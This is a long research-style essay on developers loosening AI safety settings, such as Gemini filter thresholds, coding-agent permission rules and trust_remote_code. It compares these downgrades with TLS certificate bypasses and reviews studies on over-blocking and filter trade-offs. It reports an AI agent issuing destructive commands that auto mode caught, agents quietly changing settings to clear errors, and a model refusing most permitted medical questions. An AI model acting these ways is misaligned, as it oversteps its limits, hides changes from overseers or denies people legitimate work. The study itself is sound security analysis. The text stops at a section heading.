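| Flash 2-0 doesn't respect BLOCK_NONE on ALL harm categories | May 2025 | 1,715 |
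| Editing safety settings doesn't WORK. Can someone help me, please? | June 2024 | 933 |

The counts come from lists of related threads that the forum shows beneath two other posts. One is by NeonByteNomad, who only wanted to know the default settings and got a link to Google's guide. The other is a reply in *Safety settings 2025 Update?*, where Tim_Zaplatov (2025) told another developer that they were "in the same boat" and pointed to "my fix". Four people liked that reply.

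The two lists also show that people kept reading the thread about turning off "safty" after its last post in August 2024. It had 1,411 views in the older list, from May 2025 or later, and 1,786 in the newer one, from January 2026 or later.

These numbers are small next to the 30,000 views that Fahl and colleagues found for threads about trusting all certificates, but Google's forum is only one of many places to ask. Views also include repeat visits, and they can't show whether anyone changed a setting.

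Two of the four threads are by people who were still being blocked after trying to change their filters. The same thing happened to a Gemini 3 Pro user in *Why am i still seeing "Content blocked?"*, who had chosen "block none" everywhere. A reply suggested trying OFF instead, and said some underlying filters cannot be turned off. The adjustable filters were already letting everything through, so one of the fixed filters was probably responsible, in which case OFF wouldn't have helped.

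Developers sometimes turn off the filters when something else is causing the problem. One developer in *Safety settings 2025 Update?* struggled all day, removed all the safety settings, and then found that moving the app to another server fixed it. Turning off Gemini's filters often doesn't solve the developer's problem, whereas a TLS recipe that accepts every certificate reliably removes the certificate error. Developers may therefore be less likely to keep the Gemini recipe, or they may just look for a stronger one.

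With model files, the safe setting itself stops the developer. *PickleBall* (2025) tested 1,426 popular model repositories on Hugging Face that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them, or 15.4 percent, at least one model would not load with PyTorch's weights_only protection on. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Many of the downloads may have gone through other libraries that load files in their own way, so the figure shows how many people could run into an error, not how many did.

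In *Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) studied trust_remote_code, the option that lets a model's author run code on the user's computer. Of 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face, 36,697 (1.7 percent) contained such code. A search of GitHub for the option and its PyTorch equivalent found more than 13,000 issues (reports of bugs and other problems), but most of those probably just include the option in a pasted snippet. The researchers kept only issues with the option in the title, then read them and narrowed the set to 222. They analyzed these along with pull requests and forum posts, for a total of 612 discussions. Many developers complained that a model wouldn't load. Some thought the option only gave permission to read a model's metadata.

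### What the guides offer

A developer who searches for help with a blocked Gemini response may find the guide to pyvideotrans, an open-source program for translating videos. The guide includes Python code that sets all four adjustable filters to BLOCK_NONE, but warns that Gemini may still filter some content. People who only want to translate videos don't need to copy the code, because the program they install already uses that setting.

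The guide is also available at a third pyvideotrans address. Anyone counting guides that recommend BLOCK_NONE would count this one three times unless they noticed that all three addresses have the same guide.

A guide to Gemini's safety settings on Mintlify, a documentation host, has the opposite problem of being out of date. It recommends BLOCK_NONE in every category to minimize blocking, with a warning to do this only in controlled environments. Gemini 2.5 Flash's filters are off by default, but the guide gives the old default of blocking medium and above. The recipe therefore removes almost no filtering from that model. Another example sets the filter for dangerous content to BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH, which turns the filter on, though readers who believe the stated default will think they are loosening it.

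Some guides also misdescribe what the settings do. With BLOCK_NONE, the adjustable filter for the sexually explicit category blocks neither suggestive nor explicit content, but adhdecode's *gemini api safety settings configuration* says the setting allows only suggestive content. A developer who trusts this explanation could turn the filter off while believing that it still blocks explicit content.

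At least one tutorial recommends filters stricter than the default on recent models. Theneuralbase's guide for beginners advises blocking content rated medium and above in tools for customers, and never using BLOCK_NONE in features open to the public.

A few guides can show that such recipes exist, but not how common they are. Fischer and colleagues could label every relevant Stack Overflow snippet because the site publishes an archive of its posts. Nobody has assembled a similar collection of guides to AI settings, which are scattered across project sites, blogs and forums.

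For trust_remote_code, the most obvious place to find a recipe is the model's page on Hugging Face, where model authors usually post code for loading it. Siddiq and colleagues found that the site shows a prominent banner about the option, but that the snippets carry no warning. When a developer copies a snippet, the banner is not copied with it.

### How many projects loosen agent permissions?

Coding agents are the easiest AI systems to study in public code because many read their settings from files inside the project. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) lists the files that five agents use, including Claude Code's settings file and Codex's configuration file. A researcher can search GitHub for those file names and read what developers have allowed the agents to do.

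Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (*Scanning the Harness*, 2026) used a scanner to search 2,660 projects with agent configurations for settings that let the agent run broad classes of commands without asking. One such setting lets it run any Python program. They then checked the results with a second program, an AI model and a human reviewer.

Such rules appeared in the settings files of 67 projects, or 2.5 percent. Files called skills, which give an agent instructions for a particular task, can also approve commands. Counting skills as well, 165 projects (6.2 percent) approved commands broadly. The paper's headline figure of 15.4 percent is higher because it includes projects that fetch outside tools without specifying an exact version, which is a different risk.

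The percentages depend heavily on which projects are counted. Many of the 2,660 projects had no settings file that could contain a broad rule. The 67 projects make up 12.6 percent of the 533 that had settings or hooks (scripts that run at set points in an agent's work).

UpGuard's *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026) gives a much higher figure. The security company examined more than 18,000 Claude configuration files from public GitHub repositories and reported that one in five developers let agents take high-risk actions without oversight. But it counted files, and one developer can have several. The files were also unusual because developers normally keep their local settings out of shared code, as UpGuard acknowledges. Those who shared theirs may be less careful than most, or they may have had nothing to hide.

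Another reason these files contain so many permissions is that Claude Code offers the answer "Yes, and don't ask again" at many of its permission prompts. When a developer chooses it for a command, Claude Code adds a rule allowing that command to the local settings file, according to Anthropic's documentation. If thousands of developers approve the same command this way, thousands of files will contain the same line without any of those developers having copied it.

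In this case, the tool that interrupts the developer also supplies the weaker setting. The developer doesn't search for a recipe or copy one, so two steps of the TLS chain are missing. Nobody has reported what share of permissions get into the files this way.

*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that run automatically on GitHub, for instance to review code that strangers submit. The researchers searched more than 196,000 repositories and found 6,345 that had used such agents. Of the workflows that let a comment or an issue start the agent, 85 percent restricted who could start it, but only 19 percent stated what the agent's access token was allowed to do. The researchers also found 327 workflows with a trigger that can expose a project's secrets to outside contributors, and only 55 percent of those restricted who could activate it.

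A missing restriction isn't necessarily a downgrade, because the developer may never have had a stricter default to change. It is more like the tutorial that leaves out moderation. Still, these figures show that developers take some precautions much more often than others.

A count of declared settings also doesn't show what an agent can do. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) includes a Claude Code settings file that allows every shell command but also turns on a sandbox and blocks web access. A scanner looking for unrestricted commands would flag the file, even though the research team had taken reasonable care.

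### Which studies come closest to measuring copying?

Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, looked for identical files in 10,008 public repositories. After adjusting for forks (copies of whole projects), Madatha found that 10.1 percent of the files had an exact duplicate in another repository. Madatha concludes that agent configurations spread between projects as undeclared shared components.

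The figure doesn't support that conclusion well. Of the roughly 30,581 files behind it, 24,436 were GitHub workflows, which mostly do routine jobs such as running tests, and only 6,145 were agent configurations. Madatha doesn't report how many of the duplicates were agent files. Even if many were, few would have loosened a permission, since only 31 agent files declared any permissions that the search could recognize. Finding a duplicate also doesn't show where either copy came from. Madatha works for a technology company and uses the paper to present a tool for managing these files.

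The study has some evidence on the last step, where nobody reviews the setting afterwards. Developers had never changed 58 percent of the agent configuration files after adding them. But the median file was only four months old, so many had existed too briefly to need a change. Allowing for age, developers changed the agent files somewhat less often than the workflows, with a median of 0.4 changes a month compared with 0.6.

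Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Code Smells*, scanned 692 open-source projects that call language models. They looked for nine kinds of poor practice, which didn't include loosened content filters. In 93 projects (13.4 percent), they found calls that set several overlapping controls on the randomness of a model's output. They suggest that some teams had copied these combinations from examples or tutorials, which is plausible, but they didn't check.

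Siddiq and colleagues counted models that come with custom code, but not the apps whose developers turned on trust_remote_code. Kapner and colleagues say they did not analyze where the settings came from.

Researchers have measured parts of the chain for agent permissions, and they have good evidence of demand for the options that let model files run code. For content filters, there is almost no evidence beyond forum threads and guides. No one knows whether developers paste these recipes into released products at anything like the rate seen on Android.

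### Three reasons for identical settings

If a researcher finds the same Gemini settings in a thousand projects, with every safety filter turned off, the developers may have copied them from a guide or got them from a template or library without choosing them. Or each developer may have read Google's documentation and written the same settings independently.

Shared code can multiply one person's choice here too, as it did with TLS. A Mintlify guide to a library for Kotlin, a language common in Android apps, describes a Gemini wrapper that allows sexually explicit content by default. Ogenrwot and colleagues saw one choice affect many projects when organizations stopped using agents. In one case, the software company Pulumi removed the setup files for GitHub's Copilot agent from 33 of its repositories together. Treating these as 33 separate decisions would greatly overstate how many decisions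 were made.

Even published research contains such duplicates. The settings file from the social science paper also appears, with the same instructions, in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026). The most likely explanation is that one group reused its template.

Independent use is just as plausible for Gemini. In the forum thread *block_reason=&lt;BlockedReason.OTHER*, a developer with a blocked request describes looking in the documentation, finding the parameters that turn blocking off, and adding them. Anyone else who did this would write nearly the same lines. The researchers behind *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations* (2024) also chose BLOCK_NONE when they had Gemini rate summaries, and they had an ordinary reason to, since a blocked response would leave a gap in their data. (Gemini still refused 80 of the samples in one dataset.)

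Google's own examples can help distinguish between these explanations. Several of its samples set all four filters to the strictest level, and an example in the current Gemini API guide also tightens a filter. A block that turns every filter off can't be an unchanged copy of any of these. Few developers would choose the strictest level in every category themselves, so the number of projects that have it would give a rough idea of how often people paste Google's code without editing it. Projects that still contain the sample prompt asking for insults to the universe would certainly be copies.

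### A study that could tell them apart

Much of the material for a better study already exists. Ogenrwot and colleagues have published the full dated history of the agent workflows they found. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) contains the complete text of 18,167 configuration files from 4,738 repositories. Anyone studying Gemini's filters would have to collect the code first.

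The sample should include every project that calls Gemini, whatever its settings, to avoid the bias in the 89 percent figure for Android's configuration files. The researchers also need each project's history to see when a setting first appeared.

For every loosened setting, they would then look up that model's default on that date. This won't always be possible. In 55 percent of the projects that Chenail-Larcher and colleagues scanned, at least one call used a model name that didn't specify an exact version, so it may be impossible to tell from the code alone which default applied.

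Agent settings need the same care. Kapner and colleagues' scanner at first wrongly flagged rules that allow any use of "find", a command for locating files, because it can also run other programs. Claude Code still asks for permission before "find" does that. The second program, meant to check the scanner, had the same error, and correcting it removed 62 findings. A setting can also stop working. Since version 2.1.257, Claude Code has ignored a project's settings file if the file sets bypass mode, so a line that was a downgrade in earlier versions now has no effect.

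Next, the researchers would group forks and projects built from the same template, and count each group once. The remaining cases would be either copying or independent use, and provenance markers can identify some of the copying.

The pyvideotrans guide has two details that could help identify code copied from it. It names its list "safetySettings", while Google's Python examples use "safety_settings", and it uses an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Either detail alone is weak evidence of copying, and programmers who know JavaScript often write names like "safetySettings" anyway. Finding both together, with the safety categories in the same order, would be stronger evidence. The adhdecode guide includes a threshold called BLOCK_HIGH_AND_ABOVE, which isn't on Google's list. This would be a very distinctive marker, but code that used it would probably fail, so few copies would remain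 in use.

Dates help check whether a project copied a marker from the guide. If the marker appeared in the project before the guide came out, the guide's author may have copied from that project, or both may have copied from something older.

The following numbers are invented to show how the calculation would work:

| Stage | Invented number |
|---|---|
| Projects that call Gemini | 40,000 |
| Projects with all four filters set to allow everything | 3,000 |
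| Projects where this loosened the default at the time | 1,500 |
| Cases left after merging forks and templates | 1,200 |
| Cases with guide A's misspelled comment | 90 |
| Cases with guide B's odd variable name | 30 |

Guide A's comment never appears before the guide's publication, so the researchers can attribute those 90 cases to the guide or to something that reproduced it. Guide B's variable name appears in four projects that are older than the guide. Those 30 cases still point to copying, but guide B may not be where it started, so the researchers leave them out. The lower bound on copying from the guides is then:

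90 / 1,200 = 7.5%

The true share is almost certainly higher, because many developers delete comments or rename variables when they paste. To find out how many, the researchers could give guide A to a group of developers, ask them to fix a blocked request, and see how often the misspelled comment survives. If *M* is the number of marked cases and *r* is the share of copies that keep the marker, the estimated number of copies is:

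C = M / r

If 30 percent of the developers kept the comment, the 90 marked cases would imply about 300 copies, or 25 percent of the total. At 50 percent the estimate falls to 180 copies, and at 20 percent it rises to 450. People in an experiment may tidy their code more or less than they would at work, so this estimate is much less reliable than the lower bound, which doesn't depend on *r*.

The dates can also give an upper bound. Suppose developers had added the setting in 240 of the 1,200 cases before the earliest known guide appeared. Those cases can't have been copied from the guides, so the guides account for at most 80 percent. A range from 7.5 to 80 percent is wide, but both ends are based on evidence, and the upper one would be wrong only if the researchers had missed an older guide.

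Markers can't show whether a developer read the guide or got the same code from a colleague or a coding assistant. To find out, the researchers would have to ask, like Bai and colleagues, who wrote to developers whose code matched a forum post. The researchers could contact the developers of the 90 marked projects and a random selection of the others and ask where the settings came from, without mentioning the guide.

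Public repositories are also incomplete because some developers don't commit their agents' guidance files, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). To get closer to released products, researchers could look for the safety thresholds in phone apps that call Gemini directly, as they looked for empty trust managers in Android apps.

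## When is loosening an AI filter reasonable, and when is it harmful?

Some apps need a looser filter, so even a perfect count of copied filter settings would not show how many were mistakes. A tool for doctors, lawyers, moderators or novelists regularly handles text about violence, sex and self-harm, and a default filter may block some of the work the tool was built for.

### How often do filters block harmless work?

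Emergency doctors write about overdoses, assaults and suicide attempts. *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models* used GPT-4 on Azure to search 200 emergency department notes for signs that a patient had been in prison. Azure's content filter blocked three of the notes, and the study left them out of its results. That is only 1.5 percent, but the missing notes are probably not a random sample. A note that sets off a filter for violence or self-harm is more likely to describe an assault or a suicide attempt, so a hospital using such a tool could miss some of the patients it most needs to find.

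Moderation is the clearest case for loosening a filter, since a program that sorts abusive comments has to read them, and a filter on its prompts removes the material it is supposed to judge. Lawyers have the same problem with witness statements. Google gives medical and historical discussions of violence as examples of text that can have a low probability of harm but a high severity. On Google Cloud, either score can trigger a block, so if a developer turns the filters on, they may block this kind of text on severity alone.

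The largest measured case of over-blocking in medicine involved a safeguard that developers could not adjust. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model eight sets of questions for *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. The model refused 17.4 percent of a set modeled on US medical licensing exams and 99.4 percent of a set that asks for rare diseases matching a list of symptoms. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused almost none of either. In six of the eight sets, Fable 5 refused at least 8 percent of the questions. (The paper reports five sets, but its figures show six.) When the researchers reworded the rare disease prompt to sound less clinical, the model answered only 104 of the 1,115 questions it had refused.

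Okonkwo and colleagues couldn't tell what was causing the refusals. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) has since provided a likely explanation. The company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because Fable 5 could help someone develop a biological weapon. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier that blocked these queries. In the company's own tests, this cut the number of biology queries diverted to a less capable model by about 85 percent. Developers could not have achieved this by pasting in a setting.

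Other recent tests found very few refusals. *HealMed* (2026) tested open-ended medical questions in nine languages and found outright refusal rates of 0.44 percent for GPT-4o, 0.06 percent for GPT-5.4 and zero for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4o's rate reached 2 percent in Zulu, but that was only eight of 400 responses. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a mental health test, 18 of 20 models refused nothing. Claude Opus 5 refused 10 of 610 conversations, including clinicians' questions about patient care, and Fable 5 refused three.

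These figures weaken the case for loosening, since a developer who follows an old tutorial may be fixing a problem that has mostly gone away. But both tests counted refusals by models, and an adjustable filter can block a message before it reaches the model. Test questions are also tidier than what patients write.

### What does a stricter filter cost?

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) measured missed harm and over-blocking on the same system. They used Jev, a model that answers a developer's question with a probability, to estimate how likely a prompt was to be harmful, and placed it in front of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They tested the system on 720 prompts labeled harmful and 250 safe prompts, such as "How do I best choke an opponent in Judo?", from a collection designed to expose excessive caution.

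| Setup | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 527 of 720 (73.2%) | 3 of 250 (1.2%) |
| Input gate: block any prompt scoring 0.5 or more | 17 of 720 (2.4%) | 27 of 250 (10.8%) |
| Tiered gate: block at 0.9 or more, check the answer if the prompt scores from 0.3 to 0.9 | 40 of 720 (5.6%) | 10 of 250 (4.0%) |

The input gate blocked "What is suicide?", which a health app should be able to answer. The tiered gate let the model answer, classified the answer as harmless and passed it on. But the input gate allowed a question about staging a massacre for a TV show, and the tiered gate blocked the answer.

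The extra check on answers helped less than the choice of threshold. When the researchers raised the input gate's threshold from 0.5 to 0.765, it refused the same share of safe prompts as the tiered gate, 4.0 percent, and the model answered only 4.6 percent of the harmful ones. A retuned tiered gate did slightly better, at 3.9 percent. Loosening the input gate therefore cut wrongful refusals from 27 to 10, but the model answered about 16 more harmful prompts.

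"Answered" here means only that the model didn't refuse. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and judged 34 harmful. A larger model would probably refuse more of these prompts on its own, so a gate would make less difference.

Whether the gate is worth having also depends on how common harmful prompts are. If *h* is the share of prompts that are harmful, the number of extra refusals for each harmful prompt that no longer gets an answer is:

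N = (1 − h) × 0.096 / (h × 0.708)

The 0.096 is the rise in the refusal rate for safe prompts, and the 0.708 is the fall in the answer rate for harmful ones. N is 1.2 if one prompt in ten is harmful, and 135 if one in a thousand is. A clinic's patients rarely ask for anything harmful, so a gate like this would mostly get in their way. The real N would be lower than 135, because most messages to a clinic sound less alarming than the safe prompts in this test. The formula also treats every harmful answer as equally bad, but stopping one that helps a child hurt herself may justify annoying even 135 adults.

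Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off between commercial products in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*. They tested each product on several kinds of attack and on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, from fields such as medicine and law. They reported F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and reflect both missed attacks and false alarms. On one set of harmless prompts, Azure's filter scored 1.000 and Amazon's scored 0.938. On a set of attacks called SAGE, Azure's scored 0.010 and Amazon's scored 0.922. If every prompt in SAGE is harmful, a score of 0.010 means that Azure's filter caught about one in 200. It did much better on some other attacks, scoring 0.816 on a set of prompt injections.

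All five researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the products they tested, and several had helped create SAGE. They conclude that every gain in safety makes something else worse, yet Enkrypt's product scored above 0.9 on both of those sets and was one of the fastest. The comparison is stronger evidence that products differ than that this trade-off is unavoidable. It also can't show what happens when a developer loosens one product's threshold.

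### What happens when the setting moves to another app?

A threshold chosen for one set of messages may not suit another. Cognetti and Krishnamachari picked thresholds on 60 percent of their prompts so that the system would refuse at most 10 percent of the safe ones. On the remaining prompts, which came from the same collections, it refused 14 percent of the safe ones. The difference could be chance, because the remainder included only about 100 safe prompts. Another app's messages may be nothing like the prompts used to pick the thresholds.

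Suppose one of Ines's colleagues leaves the clinic to build a homework helper for twelve-year-olds and reuses the clinic's working Azure configuration, which blocks only high-severity content. At the clinic, the summaries go to nurses, who are trained to deal with patients' accounts of self-harm and would notice if a summary contained something dangerous. The homework helper's answers go straight to a child, so nobody would catch the medium-severity content that the filter lets through, which on Azure includes advice on how to self-harm.

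Toys with built-in chatbots can expose children to dangerous or sexual content. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports on seven that the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested for its annual toy report. A $120 stuffed panda from GoLabs listed ten places to find knives around the house. A plastic bunny from Alilo, sold for children as young as three, gave advice on padded cuffs and safe words. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled the toys that PIRG had flagged, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026).

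No public evidence shows that anyone loosened a safety setting on these toys. Both had safety filters, which became less reliable as conversations went on. The filters may have been weak from the start, or the toy makers may have tested them only in short conversations. The source of the bunny's model is also uncertain. After PIRG's tests in 2025, OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no traffic from Alilo's domain, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

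The tests do support the narrower claim that companies sell children's products built on models meant for adults, without a reliable check. Providers do little to stop this when a developer signs up. Futurism reports that when PIRG tried signing up with five companies, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions, and only Anthropic asked what the product was for and whether minors would use it. PIRG then built a chatbot that simulated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each.

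A toy maker can add the missing safety check itself. In 2025, FoloToy's Kumma bear held long conversations about sex and told PIRG's testers where to find knives and matches. In the 2026 tests, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, including long ones.

No public report appears to trace a serious injury to a content filter that a developer had loosened. This is only weak evidence that loosening filters is safe, because filter settings are usually private, and an investigator who sees only a harmful answer can't tell whether the filter was loose, missing or wrong. The risk of skipping permission prompts has a better-documented example, in which Claude issued destructive commands at Anthropic, but this was a near miss because auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

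### How do AI filters differ from certificate checks?

Certificate validation protects an app's users from attackers on the network, and every user needs that protection. With an AI filter, it matters who is asking, because the danger may come from a user who wants help hurting somebody, or from the model, which may give a distressed person bad advice. Anthropic points out that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom. A classifier that sees only the question may not be able to distinguish such a scientist from an attacker. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field more permissive safeguards for biology. These looser rules depend on who the user is, so a stranger can't get them by pasting a line of code.

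Loosening an AI filter leaves other safety layers in place, unlike skipping a certificate check, but how well those layers work varies a lot. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, 22 of the 720 harmful prompts got past the input gate, and the model refused only five of them. Removing the gate raised the number of harmful prompts answered from 17 to 527. The increase would be far smaller with a model that refused nearly all harmful prompts by itself. Developers who rely on the remaining layers need to test them without the filter and in long conversations, where the toys failed.

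Broken certificate code stays in an app until its developer releases an update and the user installs it, which can take years. A provider can change a hosted filter for everyone at once, as Anthropic did in August 2026. It can also cut off a customer, as OpenAI did when it suspended Kumma's maker after PIRG's 2025 report, according to Michigan Public (2025).

This control has limits. If a provider makes a default stricter, a looser threshold written into a developer's code will normally override it, so a weakened setting that was pasted in can stay in effect. A provider can't easily cut off a company whose traffic it can't identify, and it has no control over a model that developers have downloaded and run themselves. Providers can also remove protection centrally, as Google did when it turned Gemini's adjustable filters off by default.

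A program can check whether the name on a certificate matches without knowing what the app is for. Whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgment, and both people and programs get it wrong. One of the researchers read the 13 answers that Jev had blocked in the tiered setup and found that six were harmless.

How cautious a filter should be is also a matter of judgment. Anthropic's biology classifier blocks some questions that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin. The company argues that misuse could be catastrophic, and that perfecting the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. That reasoning is much less persuasive for a filter that interrupts a crime novelist. "Never switch this off" is good advice about certificate validation, but for AI filters it would be wrong often enough that developers might start to ignore it.

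### How can a reviewer tell a considered downgrade from a careless one?

A loosened setting looks the same whether it is reasonable or harmful, so a reviewer has to find out how the developer arrived at it. The table applies five questions to Ines's clinic, first with the recipe she pasted and then with a change she could have made instead.

| Question | The pasted recipe | A considered change |
|---|---|---|
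| What harmless content was the filter blocking? | Patients' accounts of past self-harm | The same |
| Does the change cover only that content? | No, it also loosens the filter on the model's responses | Yes, it loosens only the self-harm filter on patients' messages |
| Who will see what now gets through? | Ines didn't ask | Nurses, who have agreed to it |
| What replaces the missing check? | Nothing | The filter on responses stays at its default, and a nurse compares unusual summaries with the original messages |
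| How did she test it, and when will she look again? | She saw that the error was gone | She tried messages that should pass and some that should not, and will repeat this when the model or the users change |

The recipe passes the first question, because Ines had a real problem, but it fails the rest. A developer who can't answer the first question may be loosening the wrong thing, like the people on Google's forum who turned off Gemini's filters and were still blocked.

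Whether something has replaced the filter is the easiest question to check from outside. Google reminds developers who use looser settings that their apps must still follow its Prohibited Use Policy. If an app sets BLOCK_NONE but its code acts on the safety ratings that still come back, the developer has probably thought about a replacement. If the code doesn't use the ratings, the reviewer should ask what else is checking the output. A person or a separate service may be doing it without appearing in the code.

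How carefully a developer considers a change doesn't determine whether it causes harm. The answers also apply only to the app they were given for. If Ines's colleague copied her more careful configuration into the homework helper, children's messages about self-harm would reach a model with no nurse involved. The colleague would have to start again from the first question.

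## Do coding assistants now pass on the recipes that forums used to?

Coding assistants now answer many of the questions that developers once asked on forums, and they still produce insecure code. In a 2026 test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 misused Java's security libraries in more than a third of the valid programs it wrote. It is harder to say whether assistants are worse than forums, because their code is clearly safer than old Stack Overflow answers on some tasks but has the same faults or new ones on others.

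### How far have developers moved?

Stack Overflow received 207,204 questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (peak year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

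AI can't have caused the whole decline, because ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and that year's total was already 39 percent below the peak. Many users had complained about hostile moderation long before ChatGPT's release. But over the next three years, the yearly total fell 92 percent from its 2022 level.

These figures count questions, not readers, and about 36 million answers are still online. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 83 percent of respondents said they search online for answers and 70 percent said they ask an AI agent. For simple questions, 64 percent visit Stack Overflow less often, though 16 percent visit more often to check what an AI told them. People as well as assistants can therefore still find old forum recipes.

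The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 79 percent in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Daily use of AI agents at work rose from 14 percent in 2025 to 37 percent in April 2026, though the later figure comes from a shorter survey, described in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026). Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents choose to take part and that Stack Overflow finds them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Developers who have stopped visiting the site are less likely to see the survey, so the results may understate how many have left.

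Developers seem to have moved their familiar questions from forums to coding assistants first. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study by Sharma and Li of about 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. After ChatGPT's release, questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9 percent, unlike more ordinary ones. A certificate error on a test server is a very ordinary problem, so developers who had one were probably among the first to ask an assistant instead of a forum.

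### Where an assistant gets a recipe

When the "content_filter" error stops Ines's summaries, she can now ask a coding assistant what to do. It might suggest loosening the filter because it learned that fix in training, found a web page that recommends it, or found it already used elsewhere in her project.

Coding assistants most likely learned old TLS and encryption mistakes from their training data. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), Stack Overflow says that companies use its content to train models. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) found that models repeat mistakes people have made for years, such as writing keys into the code, and make a new one, calling functions that don't exist. The repeated mistakes are consistent with models having learned from flawed examples, but they can't show which ones. A model that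 picks the weak ECB mode may have learned it from a forum, a textbook or any of thousands of GitHub projects.

An assistant that searches the web can find advice newer than its training, which should help with AI settings because their defaults change so often. It can also find a guide that still gives Gemini's old default and repeat the mistake. Stack Overflow now has a service that lets agents look up solutions and add their own. According to Tech Times' *Stack Overflow for Agents Enters Beta* (2026), several agents verify each fix, and contributors earn a reputation tied to their login. These checks might keep out sabotage, but they will keep out downgrades only if the agents test for them, because code that accepts every certificate does make the error go away.

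The evidence that models copy flaws from their prompts is older but more direct. In *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the text of 100 Stack Overflow questions about encryption in Java, all from threads with at least one security flaw. The model repeated almost every flaw from the questions in its answers. When the researchers asked for a secure solution, it fixed the flaws in 42 cases, and when they pointed to the exact line, it fixed 26 more. Most of the remaining cases used an encryption mode called CBC, which the researchers counted as a flaw, although it can be safe if the program also checks that nobody has altered the message.

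GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so these numbers are historical. But today's agents are in a similar position whenever they open a project in which someone has already turned off certificate validation. If they treat the existing code as the project's convention, they can repeat the downgrade in the code they add.

Agents also take over steps that developers used to do themselves. On a forum, Ines had to find the recipe, choose it over other answers and paste it, and she could have noticed what it did at any of those steps. An agent can read the error, change the setting, rerun the app and report that the summaries work. Ines may learn about the change only if she reads the edited files. Debugging is already one of the main uses of AI in the 2026 survey, at 61 percent.

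### How do assistants compare with Stack Overflow?

In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, Rashidi (2026) collected 117 Stack Overflow answers and 411 answers from nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The answers gave code for 31 tasks, such as storing passwords and querying a database. A program scored each answer from −1 to 1 by subtracting the share of insecure patterns it found from the share of secure ones. The models averaged 0.40 and the Stack Overflow answers 0.12.

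| Pattern | Stack Overflow | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Protects passwords with a strong method | 17% | 100% |
| Verifies the signature on a login token | 65% | 95% |
| Lets any website read the app's data | 25% | 32% |
| Runs a command through the system shell | 14% | 42% |
| Contains a secret, such as a password for another service | 0% | 36% |

Models did best where a well-known library function is the right answer and the popular forum answers are older than the current advice. They did worst where a complete program needs a secret that only the developer knows. Forum answers usually leave the secret for the reader to fill in, but the models wrote a placeholder, which works in a test and becomes a weakness if nobody replaces it.

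Some of these percentages come from very few answers. Six Stack Overflow answers covered storing passwords, so the 17 percent is a single answer, and the 14 percent for shell commands is one answer out of seven. At least eight tasks had no Stack Overflow answer. The overall score also favors long programs. The models wrote 50 lines on average, compared with 14 in the forum answers, and a 14-line answer to a narrow question has little room for every recommended protection. The difference in scores is probably real for passwords and login tokens, where it is large and fits the changes in official advice, but the evidence for a difference on other tasks is much weaker.

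The third row of the table is the closest to a recipe. Browsers stop one website from reading another's data unless the second site allows it. The developer sees an error, and the quickest fix is a wildcard that allows every site. Rashidi prints one Stack Overflow answer on this subject that has a score of 375. The figures show that models use the wildcard slightly more often than forum answers do, although Rashidi writes the opposite. The model answer meant to illustrate the safer approach also contains the wildcard. On this problem, the models seem to repeat the forum's recipe with little change.

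Rashidi's results also conflict on a second downgrade. Spring, a framework for Java web apps, by default stops other websites from submitting forms in a user's name. Rashidi reports that some models switched off this protection, as tutorials often do, but the figures show it switched off in no model answers and in about one in eight forum answers.

### Do newer models still get certificate checks wrong?

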